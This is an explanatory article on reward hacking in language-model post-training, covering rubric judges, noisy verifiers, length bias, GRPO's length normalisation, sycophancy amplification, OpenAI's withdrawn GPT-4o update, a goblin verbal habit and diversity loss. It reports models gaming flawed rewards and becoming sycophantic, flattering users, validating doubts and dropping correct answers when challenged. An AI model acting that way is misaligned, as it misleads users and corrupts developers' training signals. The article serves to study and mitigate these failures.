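Developers increasingly have a language model score open-ended answers against a rubric, a list of criteria written for each prompt. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on medical and science questions with GRPO. They used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, in some runs and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, in others. Three frontier models from different companies then checked the same answers against the same rubrics.

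With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising while the panel's scores levelled off. The researchers measured how often the whole panel rejected a criterion that the training judge had newly marked as met. In medicine, this share rose from 39% to 65% over training with the weak judge. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The weak judge made about seven times as many such mistakes, but both judges erred in similar ways. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, left the required point unstated or only touched on the right topic.

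The rubrics were incomplete, which remained a problem even with a better judge. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the starting model's answers on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without one. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain and under 9% to errors or faults it should avoid. That imbalance probably contributed to the decline, though the researchers did not train on a rebalanced rubric to test this. They also ran each configuration only once, and the panel consisted of models, so some shared bias may remain.

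### Flaws in checkable rewards

A program that checks answers can fail too. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes its errors with two rates: ρ⁺, the chance that it accepts a wrong answer, and ρ⁻, the chance that it rejects a correct one. A correct answer then earns 1 − ρ⁻ on average and a wrong one earns ρ⁺, so the difference between them is

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

If the checker accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones, J is 0.7. The learning signal is 30% weaker than with a perfect checker but still favours correct answers. If J were below zero, the signal would favour wrong ones.

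This result assumes that the checker's mistakes depend only on whether an answer is correct. But a checker may accept one kind of wrong answer every time, and RL will make that kind more common. For example, the programming reward that Wen and colleagues used gave full marks to any program that passed the two easiest tests, even if it failed all the others. Even a perfect check of the final answer will reward a correct result reached by faulty reasoning.

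*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) notes that rule-based checkers for mathematics often reject correct answers written in an unexpected form, while model judges tend to accept wrong ones. The paper tests an appeals process in which a small language model reviews the answers that the rule-based checker rejected. This can restore credit to correct answers, but it can't catch wrong answers that the checker accepted.

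### What the remedies fix and leave

Reward ensembles average the scores of several reward models. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the resulting policy's true reward approaches the ideal at a rate of 1/√n, where n is the number of models. Four models therefore halve the random error of one. But the proof assumes that the models are right on average. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise. Averaging removes only the noise. If every model overrates confident answers by half a point, their average will also overrate them by half a point. Reward models trained on the same labels are likely to share such errors.

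**Fresh comparisons** address the problem of unfamiliar answers. The developer periodically collects new judgements of the current policy's answers and retrains the reward model on them. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a run into k equal rounds adds b · d · log k to the final true reward. In the earlier example, a single run to d = 7.4 ended with a gain of zero, but two rounds covering the same total distance would end at about 2.6, nearly twice the single-run peak. The gain in practice would probably be smaller, because the calculation assumes that each new reward model is as reliable as the first and that distances simply add up. The researchers did not test it. New labels also don't remove ordinary noise or correct mistakes that evaluators keep making. People who accept a persuasive wrong answer in the first round will probably accept it again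 in the second.

The comparisons have to be new. When Gao and colleagues trained a reward model on the same data four times, the final true reward did not change, but four times as much data improved it substantially.

**Early stopping** ends training before quality declines. It requires only that the developer know when to stop, but the training reward doesn't show this. In the weak-judge runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, the reward was still rising when training ended, long after the panel's scores had peaked. They propose a cheaper signal than a panel. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the developer compares how probable the policy makes those answers with and without the rubric. When the gap stops closing, the policy has stopped learning the rubric's criteria. This signal peaked within 100 training steps of the panel's score in every run.

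Stopping training early limits the damage from a flawed reward but doesn't fix the flaw, and it gives up any improvement that a better reward would have allowed. It also depends on a signal that can detect the flaw. In the strong-judge runs, the panel's rubric score and the probability signal both kept improving to the end, even though judges without a rubric preferred the model from before training.

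Two methods from 2026 target the rubric itself. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random 30–50% of the criteria from the reward at each step, so the policy never trains for long against one fixed target. This makes existing criteria harder to exploit but doesn't add missing ones. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair defective rubrics before RL begins, on the grounds that fixes applied during training leave the defects in place.

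## Length, flattery and repeated phrasing

Users can see some reward errors without a gold model or a panel of judges, because the answers are too long, flatter them or repeat the same phrases. Most of these habits start as a small bias in the reward, which RL amplifies. The training algorithm also causes reasoning models to write long answers.

### Length as a shortcut to reward

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the reward gained in RLHF came from length alone. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with PPO on three sets of preferences: human judgements of answers to open-ended questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical answers (Stack) and machine-made comparisons of chat replies (RLCD).

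They grouped the answers by length, in 20-token ranges, and compared the average reward before and after PPO within each group. If PPO had improved the answers beyond making them longer, its 120-token answers, for example, would score higher than the SFT model's answers of the same length.

| Preferences | Average length before and after PPO | Reward gain not explained by length | Longer answer preferred in the data | Correlation of reward with length |
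|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 tokens | 2% | 55.7% | 0.72 |
| Stack | 203 → 257 tokens | 53% | 59.6% | 0.55 |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 tokens | 27% | 63.1% | 0.67 |

The 2% for WebGPT is rough, because few answers after PPO were as short as those before it. In a run with a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the share was 15%. Stack's answers were already near the length limit, so PPO had less room to gain reward by extending them.

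The last two columns show that a weak preference for length in the data became a strong one in the reward model before RL started. People preferred the longer WebGPT answer only slightly more often than chance, yet the reward model's scores rose steeply with length. Singhal and colleagues tracked the reward models during training and found that they learned little from most pairs of answers. The pairs on which the models became confident mostly fitted the rule that longer is better, and their confident mistakes usually came from following that rule.

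The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that gave points only for coming close to a target length. Simulated annotators, built from OpenAI's models, preferred the resulting WebGPT model to the SFT model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary RLHF. On RLCD, they preferred the length-only model to the SFT model 64% of the time, compared with 63% for ordinary RLHF.

Annotators' preference for long answers can't fully explain this. The length-trained WebGPT model averaged 118 tokens. Picking the longest of eight SFT answers gave 141 tokens but won only 48% of comparisons. Without the KL penalty, the length-trained model wrote 167 tokens, but its win rate fell to 53%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the model had to reach the target length by being more descriptive.

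### Comparing answers at equal length

If judges share the labellers' taste for long answers, an ordinary win rate will count extra length as an improvement. A length-controlled win rate estimates how often the judge would prefer a model if both answers were equally long. One way to calculate it is to fit a logistic regression to the judge's choices:

log-odds of a win = q + c · d

Here d is the difference in length, c is the effect of length on the judge and q is the advantage that remains when d is zero. Suppose q is 0.2, c is 0.5 and a model's answers are always one unit longer than its rival's. The model's raw win rate is 67%, and its length-controlled win rate is 55%. The adjustment can't distinguish padding from useful detail, so a model that wrote more because its rival had left out an important step would lose credit too.

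Developers can also try to limit length during training, but Singhal and colleagues found no method that worked on all three datasets. A direct penalty on length stopped the reward from rising on WebGPT and Stack. On RLCD it cut the average answer from 94 tokens to 72, but the model won only 44% of comparisons with ordinary PPO. Tripling the KL penalty shortened WebGPT answers from 230 tokens to 120, with a win rate of 45%. Rescaling the rewards by their running average and spread shortened WebGPT answers to 128 tokens, with a win rate of 49%.

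The best result came from balancing the data, which meant discarding pairs until the longer answer won as often as the shorter one at each difference in length. On Stack, the model trained this way wrote 148 tokens on average, fewer than the SFT model, and beat ordinary PPO 57% of the time. But the WebGPT reward model was barely better than chance after the same balancing, at 52.6% accuracy, so much of its accuracy had evidently come from length. On RLCD, long answers still received higher rewards after balancing, and the policy won just 44% of comparisons.

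### Why GRPO lengthens wrong answers

A program that checks mathematics does not reward answers for being long. Yet the answers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that DeepSeek trained by applying RL directly to a base model, grew steadily longer during training. Many researchers took this as a sign that the model was learning to reflect on its work. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, identified another possible cause in GRPO's formula.

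GRPO compares each answer's reward with its group's average to calculate an advantage, which all the answer's tokens share. It then divides each answer's total loss by the answer's length. Suppose two wrong answers, one 100 tokens long and the other 1,000, each have an advantage of −1. Each token has a weight of −0.01 in the shorter answer and −0.001 in the longer one, so training discourages the longer answer's tokens only a tenth as strongly. Among correct answers, the same division favours short ones.

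Liu and colleagues' corrected version, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), divides by a constant instead. It also stops dividing rewards by their standard deviation, a step that had given extra weight to very easy and very hard questions.

Qwen2.5 1.5B models trained on MATH problems with GRPO and its modified version, Dr. GRPO, both gave longer answers as the reward rose, so some of the extra length accompanied real improvement. When the improvement slowed, GRPO's answers kept getting longer, while Dr. GRPO limited the growth. On five mathematics benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter than GRPO's, and its accuracy was about the same.

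*RL in Name Only?* (2025) supports the explanation with a different method, iterative SFT. Models trained on both correct and incorrect answers wrote longer outputs than models trained only on correct ones.

Liu and colleagues also examined five popular open-source implementations of PPO and found the same division in all of them, although PPO's own formula doesn't include it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining code, where it is harmless because every block of text has the same length. Verma recommends Dr. GRPO to developers whose models write longer answers without becoming more accurate.

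Unlike a length penalty, Dr. GRPO doesn't reward brevity. A length penalty can make the policy less accurate by rewarding shorter responses. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and the penalty subtracts 0.03 points for every thousand tokens. On a hard question, another thousand tokens might raise the chance of success from 40% to 60%, which adds 0.20 points to the expected reward, far more than the penalty subtracts. On an easier question, they might raise it from 95% to 97%. That adds only 0.02 points, less than the penalty, so training would favour stopping early and accuracy would be 2 percentage points lower.

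A length penalty need not lower accuracy if the tokens it removes didn't help the model reach the right answer. *RPO* (2026) trains models on part of their reasoning at a time. It reports higher accuracy than GRPO for models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters when the reward takes length into account. Without the length reward, accuracy sometimes fell. But that reward compensates for a weakness of RPO, so the result is poor evidence about the effect of adding a length penalty to ordinary GRPO.

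### How a slight preference for agreement grows

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta and found sycophancy in all of them. The assistants rated a text more favourably when the user claimed to have written it, leaned towards answers the user had hinted at and repeated the user's mistakes. The researchers also found, in human preference data, that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities.

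Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive how training amplifies such a preference. Suppose a user states a false belief, the reference model agrees with it 30% of the time, and labellers choose agreement over correction in 55% of comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, agreement then earns log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2, more reward than correction. The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of agreement by exp(0.2/β), where β is the weight of the KL penalty.

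| Penalty strength β | Probability of agreeing with the false belief |
|---|---|
| Reference model | 30% |
| 1 | 34% |
| 0.1 | 76% |
| 0.05 | 96% |

Labellers who preferred agreement by a small margin have produced a model that agrees almost every time. When scores vary within each kind of answer, the general formula is

increase in agreement = p(1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is the reference model's probability of agreeing with the user, m₁ is the average of exp(reward/β) over answers that agree, m₀ is the average over answers that correct the user, and Z is the average over all answers. If the reference model almost always corrects the user, p(1 − p) is close to zero, so there is little agreement to amplify.

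The formula also shows that a reward can give corrections a higher average score than agreement and still increase sycophancy, which a developer who checked only the averages would miss. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 95% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 5%, which are unusually charming, score 3. Agreement falls from 30% to 24% at β = 1 but rises to 55% at β = 0.5, because a weaker penalty shifts more probability to the few highest-scoring answers.

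Shapira and colleagues tested how often real rewards favour agreement with a user's mistake. They added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, then had a model write 64 answers to each prompt that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. On those prompts, the models would reward a policy for repeating the user's error.

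The researchers then applied best-of-n sampling to an SFT model. As they increased n, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. A version of the model trained with PPO was more sycophantic overall than the SFT model. The best-of-n test confirms the direction the theory predicts, but it doesn't retrain the model. The PPO comparison alone doesn't show what caused the difference.

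Their proposed remedy subtracts a penalty λ from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief:

λ = β · log(m₁ / m₀)

If this value is negative, they set it to zero. In the first example λ is 0.2, which exactly cancels the labellers' preference and returns agreement to 30%. The resulting policy is the closest to the ordinary RLHF result among all policies no more sycophantic than the reference model. The penalty doesn't remove the sycophancy already in the reference model.

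The penalty also requires a detector for agreement, which is difficult because a model can endorse a view by what it leaves out. A policy trained against a faulty detector may learn to flatter in ways the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty. They cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy by subtracting an agreement signal from the reward when choosing among several answers.

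### Answers that change when a user objects

Sycophancy also appears when a user responds to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and the model abandons the answer without hearing any argument against it. In tests by Shapira and colleagues, reward models favoured agreement slightly more often after this kind of objection than when the user had tentatively suggested a wrong answer at the start.

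A fair test of how a model responds to objections must include questions that it first got wrong, because changing those answers may be an improvement. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. After an objection to each answer, it changes 20 correct answers to wrong ones and corrects 15 wrong ones. Accuracy falls by only 5 points, although 35 answers have changed. A developer needs to know both that the model gave up 29% of its correct answers and that it fixed half of its mistakes. Training a model never to change its answers would bring the first figure to zero, but it would also stop the model from accepting valid corrections.

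### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because the update had made the model too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's first statement on the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. According to its fuller account of May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model had flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

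The update combined several changes, including fresher data, a different use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably increased the sycophancy, since users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

This fits a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues. They expect more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer, because someone with a mistaken belief will tend to favour an answer that agrees with it. ChatGPT's users rate answers to their own prompts. But OpenAI presented its explanation as an early assessment and did not report retraining the model without the new reward, so how much the ratings contributed is unknown.

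The new model generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests of mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but sycophancy was not on their list of things to check, and no test required for release measured it. OpenAI released the model because of the positive results from users.

The user trial was poorly suited to finding this fault because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal it had just added to the reward. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would have scored well in the trial as well as in training.

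The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. On Sunday, after seeing how the model behaved, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. It has since promised to include sycophancy tests in its release process and to treat behaviour and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

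### A verbal habit traced to one reward

A reward can also teach a model to overuse particular words. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose 175% and use of "gremlin" rose 52%.

The habit was concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality. Their conversations accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, a rate per response about 78 times higher than in other conversations. The personality's instructions called for playful language, which could explain part of the difference.

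To look for a cause in training, OpenAI compared answers to the same task with and without the creature words. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to answers with the words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. OpenAI also found that as the words became more common under the Nerdy instructions during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion without those instructions, even though the reward applied only to the Nerdy condition.

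Later training probably spread the habit further. Developers reuse a model's answers as examples for SFT, so a phrase that RL has made common can enter the training data of the next model. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the SFT data for GPT-5.5, along with an excess of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward that favoured the words and filtered them from the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it used the words more often than GPT-5.4 despite never having had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to suppress them in Codex, its coding tool.

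The case is unusually well documented because the words are easy to count and OpenAI had access to the rewards and training samples, which outsiders normally lack. A formulaic paragraph structure or an overused way of making a contrast would be harder to track, since a word search can't find every version. OpenAI's account doesn't include a second model trained without the Nerdy reward, so it doesn't show how many of the goblin mentions would have appeared anyway.

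### Writing quality in GPT-5.2

Prose can get worse in ways other than frequent mentions of goblins. At a developer town hall on January 26, 2026, a questioner told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that users found GPT-5.2's writing unwieldy and hard to read compared with GPT-4.5's. Altman replied, "I think we just screwed that up," according to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*. He said OpenAI had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering and had limited capacity to work on everything at once.

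Altman's explanation is about how OpenAI divided its effort. Writing quality may have suffered because few people were working on it, or because RL on code and mathematics changed weights that the model also used for prose. More work on writing would address the first problem, but if the second is the cause, developers would have to protect prose while they trained other skills. Altman's remarks support the first explanation and don't test the second. Comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-5.2 can't show which is right either, because the models differ in more than their RL.

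People have continued to complain about OpenAI's newer models, though not specifically about their prose. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes Altman admitting in November that the company had more work to do to make its latest models "nice to work with".

### How far RL is to blame

The division by length in GRPO is a fault in the RL algorithm as developers implemented it, whereas sycophancy starts earlier, in the reward. Shapira and colleagues point out that optimisation can amplify a bias in the reward but can't create one. When a program checks the answer, a reward for agreeing with a mistaken user means that someone specified the check badly, but when the reward comes from human preferences, it may accurately record what people liked.

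SFT can produce similar habits without any reward. Wei and colleagues (2023) found that instruction tuning, a form of SFT, made Google's PaLM models more likely to agree with users on questions of opinion. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models to favour one side of cultural disagreements, such as individual freedom against loyalty to a group. SFT, RLHF and DPO all made the models favour that side by default. With SFT, the models chose it on nearly all unseen questions after training on a small fraction of the data.

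The training made it harder to correct such a habit by asking for something else. When Dierking and colleagues told the models to answer from the opposite point of view, the models got steadily worse at it as training continued. Those experiments concerned cultural values, so they don't show how well a request for blunt criticism or plainer prose would work.

The training data in the main experiments always favoured the same side, which hides a difference between the methods. Suppose 55% of the example answers agree with the user and 45% correct them. SFT trains a model to match these proportions, so a model that learned them perfectly would agree 55% of the time. RL rewards whichever kind of answer scores higher, and with a weak KL penalty it pushes agreement towards 100%. DPO has the same optimum as RLHF, so it has the same tendency.

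## Loss of variety in open-ended answers

When the KL penalty is weak, training can turn labellers' slight preference for agreement into near-certain agreement by the model. The same amplification applies to choices where no option is wrong, such as which metaphor to use in a poem. A model that could give many acceptable answers to a request then concentrates on a few similar ones, which researchers call diversity loss or mode collapse.

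### What counts as variety

Variety within one prompt is how much a model's answers differ when it receives the same request many times. Variety across prompts is how much its answers to different requests differ from each other. A model lacks this kind if its poems about rivers and its poems about grief all have four rhyming stanzas and a hopeful ending. Variety across models is how much different models' answers to the same request differ. Someone who asks one question once won't notice a lack of variety, but a teacher reading thirty essays written with the same assistant probably will notice it.

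The simplest measures of variety count distinct sequences of words, so they miss ideas that are repeated in different words. "Time is a river that carries us all" and "We drift on the current of the years" have no two-word sequence in common, although they make the same comparison.

Embedding similarity is a closer measure of meaning. A separate model converts each answer into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts are unrelated.

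Researchers can also sort answers into clusters of meaning and calculate the effective number of clusters:

effective number = exp( −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ )

Here pᵢ is the share of answers in cluster i. If 16 answers divide evenly among four ideas, the effective number is 4. If 13 answers share one idea and the other three each use a different one, the effective number is only 2.0, although there are still four ideas.

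### How the objective concentrates probability

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, later published at ICLR 2026, argue that the usual RL objective often has a narrow optimum, so perfect training would still produce repetitive answers. In the formula for the optimal policy, the ratio between the probabilities of any two answers is

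π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = [ π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂) ] · exp( (r₁ − r₂) / β )

Suppose two answers are equally likely at the start and have rewards of 1.0 and 0.9. At β = 0.02, the first becomes exp(5), or about 148, times as likely as the second, so they end with probabilities of 99.3% and 0.7%. At β = 0.001, a value that GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, the same gap in reward makes the first answer more than 10⁴³ times as likely.

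A gap of 0.1 may not reflect any difference that people care about. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended requests. Reward models' scores agreed less well with the average ratings among answers of similar quality. Some of that drop is inevitable, because correlations tend to weaken when scores cover a narrower range. But RL will amplify differences in score whether or not they reflect what people prefer.

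*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula, that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. It proves that the optimal policy gives every answer a probability above zero if the reference model does. The proof is correct, but the conclusion holds only if collapse means that an answer's probability falls to exactly zero. Under that definition, an answer with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ has not been lost, even though no user will ever see it.

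When a program awards 1 point for any correct answer, the exponential equals 1 for any two correct answers, so the ratio between their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives one correct answer a probability of 30%, another 2%, and wrong answers the remaining 68%. If RL removes the wrong answers, the correct ones rise to about 94% and 6%, and the first is still 15 times as likely as the second. Lowering β doesn't help, because it only amplifies differences in reward and both answers earn the same reward.

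In practice, trained models can give an even narrower range of answers. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 3B to pick 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for either number. Across several penalty strengths and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended with the model producing only one number, usually 1, which the base model already produced more often.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation that concerns the path of training instead of its optimum. They consider a policy that simply maximises its average reward. In their idealised model, the ratio between two outcomes changes over time as follows:

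d/dt log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

Here p is an outcome's probability and a is its advantage over the current average reward. Two correct answers have the same advantage, but the likelier one has a larger p, so its lead grows. Suppose two correct answers start at 0.3 and 0.2, with a single wrong answer at 0.5. Under this equation, the split between the correct answers moves from 60:40 to about 83:17 by the time the policy is right 99% of the time. The split changes more slowly after that, because the advantage of a correct answer approaches zero as the average reward approaches 1.

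The paper claims that this also holds with a KL penalty, but the objective in its theorem has no such term. GX-Chen and colleagues show that with the penalty, the optimum keeps the original ratio. The two accounts are compatible if the paper's claim is limited to training without the penalty and GX-Chen and colleagues' result to training with it. When developers leave the penalty out, as some do for reasoning models, nothing in the objective favors the original ratio.

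Human preferences may add to the concentration. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute part of it to labellers who prefer typical text. Under the formula with β = 0.02, if this preference gives the likelier of the two answers above only 0.054 more reward than the other, its advantage grows from 15 to 1 to about 225 to 1.

### Where the Olmo 3 models lost their variety

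*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023), an early comparison, found that RLHF generalised better than SFT to new inputs but produced less varied answers, both to the same prompt and across different prompts. This suggested that RL caused the loss of variety.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tested 13 of the Olmo 3 models, which were released stage by stage. All 13 have 7 billion parameters. One was the base model, three came from the Think line, which reasons at length before answering, and three came from the Instruct line, which answers directly. Both lines went through SFT, DPO and then RL with checkable rewards. The other six, called RL-Zero, went straight from the base model to RL.

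The researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks, covering summarisation, code, reasoning, instruction following, creative writing and contested questions of value. They removed the Think models' reasoning and compared only the final answers. They measured variety with an adjusted count of distinct word sequences, the average distance between embeddings, the effective number of different answers, and a score for how often answers contradicted one another. The table gives the change in average embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's average distance.

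| Line | SFT | DPO | RL | Variety left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

RL contributed little to the average loss in either of the first two lines. The Think models lost most of their variety during SFT, on about 2.3 million examples written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct models were trained on data from a wider set of sources, kept more variety through SFT and then lost much of it during DPO. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO had little effect on the Think models' variety because SFT had already made their answers so similar.

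GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, is an important exception to the averages. On it, RL removed 37% of the base model's variety from the Instruct line. Such a loss would be expected if the reward concentrated probability on a single standard solution. Many of the other 14 tasks, such as writing stories, had little to do with what the RL stage rewarded.

The RL-Zero result is also less encouraging than the 93% figure suggests. These models answered 50–61% of GSM8K problems correctly on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. Judges preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. A model that has barely changed will keep its variety, so the result doesn't show that RL could have produced an equally good assistant without reducing its variety.

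The evidence about data is suggestive but doesn't come from a controlled experiment. Instruct's SFT started from the Think model, which had already lost 62% of its variety, and recovered about two-fifths of that loss. Its data differed in the number of sources, but also in format and in the kinds of task. Training the same base model on answers from two teachers and then from ten, with everything else fixed, would isolate the effect of the number of sources. All the models also sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which favours likely words more than the base model's recommended setting of 1.0.

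Embedding distance and word-based measures of variety often moved in opposite directions. In creative writing, the Think line's score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The stories became more similar even though their phrasing varied more, so a developer who tracked only the wording would have recorded an improvement.

Karouzos and colleagues also made the Think models skip reasoning before answering, to test whether it caused the loss of variety. Accuracy fell by 18% on GSM8K and 32% on a set of geometry problems, but variety stayed almost the same on nearly every task. Training had evidently narrowed the models' answers whether or not they reasoned first.

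### When a narrower range is an improvement

Much of the variety that training removes consists of wrong answers. If a base model answers "Sydney" a fifth of the time when asked for the capital of Australia, its answers are more varied than those of a model that always answers "Canberra", but they are also worse.

To estimate how much of the lost variety came from removing mistakes, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety again among correct answers only. If the loss came entirely from removing mistakes, the correct answers would be as varied as before.

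| Task | Share of the loss that remained among correct answers |
|---|---|
| IFEval, explicit instructions | 83% |
| Mathematics | 57–64% |
| MBPP, short programs | 38% |
| HumanEval, short programs | less than 10% |

On HumanEval, almost all the lost variety was among wrong programs. However, general text embeddings may miss differences between programs, and Think's correct solutions were much alike by a measure that compared their structure. On IFEval, most of the loss was among correct answers. There are many ways to write three paragraphs without commas, and the trained models used fewer of them.

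Variety among correct mathematical solutions is useful because a model that repeats one approach gains little from trying again. Losing that variety hardly matters to a user who reads only one solution.

Open-ended tasks have no set of correct answers to compare, so an evaluation has to weigh quality against variety. A model judge preferred the final Think and Instruct models' stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. In the same task, the effective number of different stories fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, a loss that becomes apparent only when many people ask for a story.

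Narrower answers are hardest to justify on contested questions. On PRISM, a collection of conversations about values and controversial subjects, the Think line lost 78% of its variety. But we can't tell from a smaller spread of embeddings which opinions have disappeared. The Think models' answers still contradicted one another on these questions, which could reflect a range of views or incoherence.

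### Whether a model can still take another view

A narrow default does little harm if users can easily override it. Dierking and colleagues give the example of an assistant that suggests recipes with meat until it learns that the user is vegan. They distinguish default collapse, in which a model favours one view when nobody has specified one, from a loss of steerability, in which it can no longer adopt a different view on request.

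Their training on cultural disagreements used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, with one reasonable answer for each end of a dimension such as individualism versus collectivism. The researchers trained separate copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 towards each end of six dimensions, then tested them on new questions, including some about work and family, which they had left out of training. A model counted as steerable on a question only if it gave the individualist answer when told to be individualist and the collectivist answer when told to be collectivist.

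Steerability fell with longer training and, under RLHF and DPO, with a weaker KL penalty. It fell later in free-form answers than in multiple-choice ones, so for a while some models could still write an argument for a position they no longer selected from a list.

Steering might fail because the model refuses the instruction or because it no longer recognises which answer fits. To find out, the researchers showed the model a description of one view and asked which answer expressed it. On most of the questions where steering failed, recognition failed too. They then trained the final Llama models on recognition questions alone. Recognition and steerability both rose from near zero to over 90%, while the models mostly kept their trained default.

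This fix is promising because it gives users back a choice while preserving what the developer wanted. But the two tests have very similar wording, and training on one may have helped with the other for that reason. The experiment was also designed to test only pressure towards a single view, whereas commercial assistants learn from a mixture of goals that may conflict.

### Similarity between models

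Jiang and colleagues argue that language models share the same narrow habits. If they do, people who use different models may still produce similar work. The researchers sampled 50 answers from every model to each of 100 open-ended requests from real conversations, and reported results for 25 leading models. Answers from the same model had an average embedding similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto, word for word, for a social media page about success.

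Those figures are hard to interpret without knowing how similar good answers normally are. Randomly paired answers to different requests scored only 0.1 to 0.2, but such pairs have no subject in common. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) examined pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and found that even these pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72.

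| Pairs of answers | Share with similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|
| Same request, different ideas (two ways of sorting) | 20–32% |
| Same request, all answers, in Jiang and colleagues' test | 61% |

So part of the measured similarity comes from texts discussing the same subject in the same format. A gap of two to three times remains. The table's last row comes from a sampling method meant to increase variety, and ordinary sampling gave figures at least as high.

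The dispute also covers the best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind*. When models wrote a metaphor about time, the answers appeared to form two groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label the comparisons in 2,150 of the original study's answers. The river appeared in 90% of them and weaving in only 3%, alongside many other rare comparisons. This pattern is one dominant metaphor rather than two clusters, and it still shows little variety. When they tested newer models on 12 topics, time was among those with the least varied answers.

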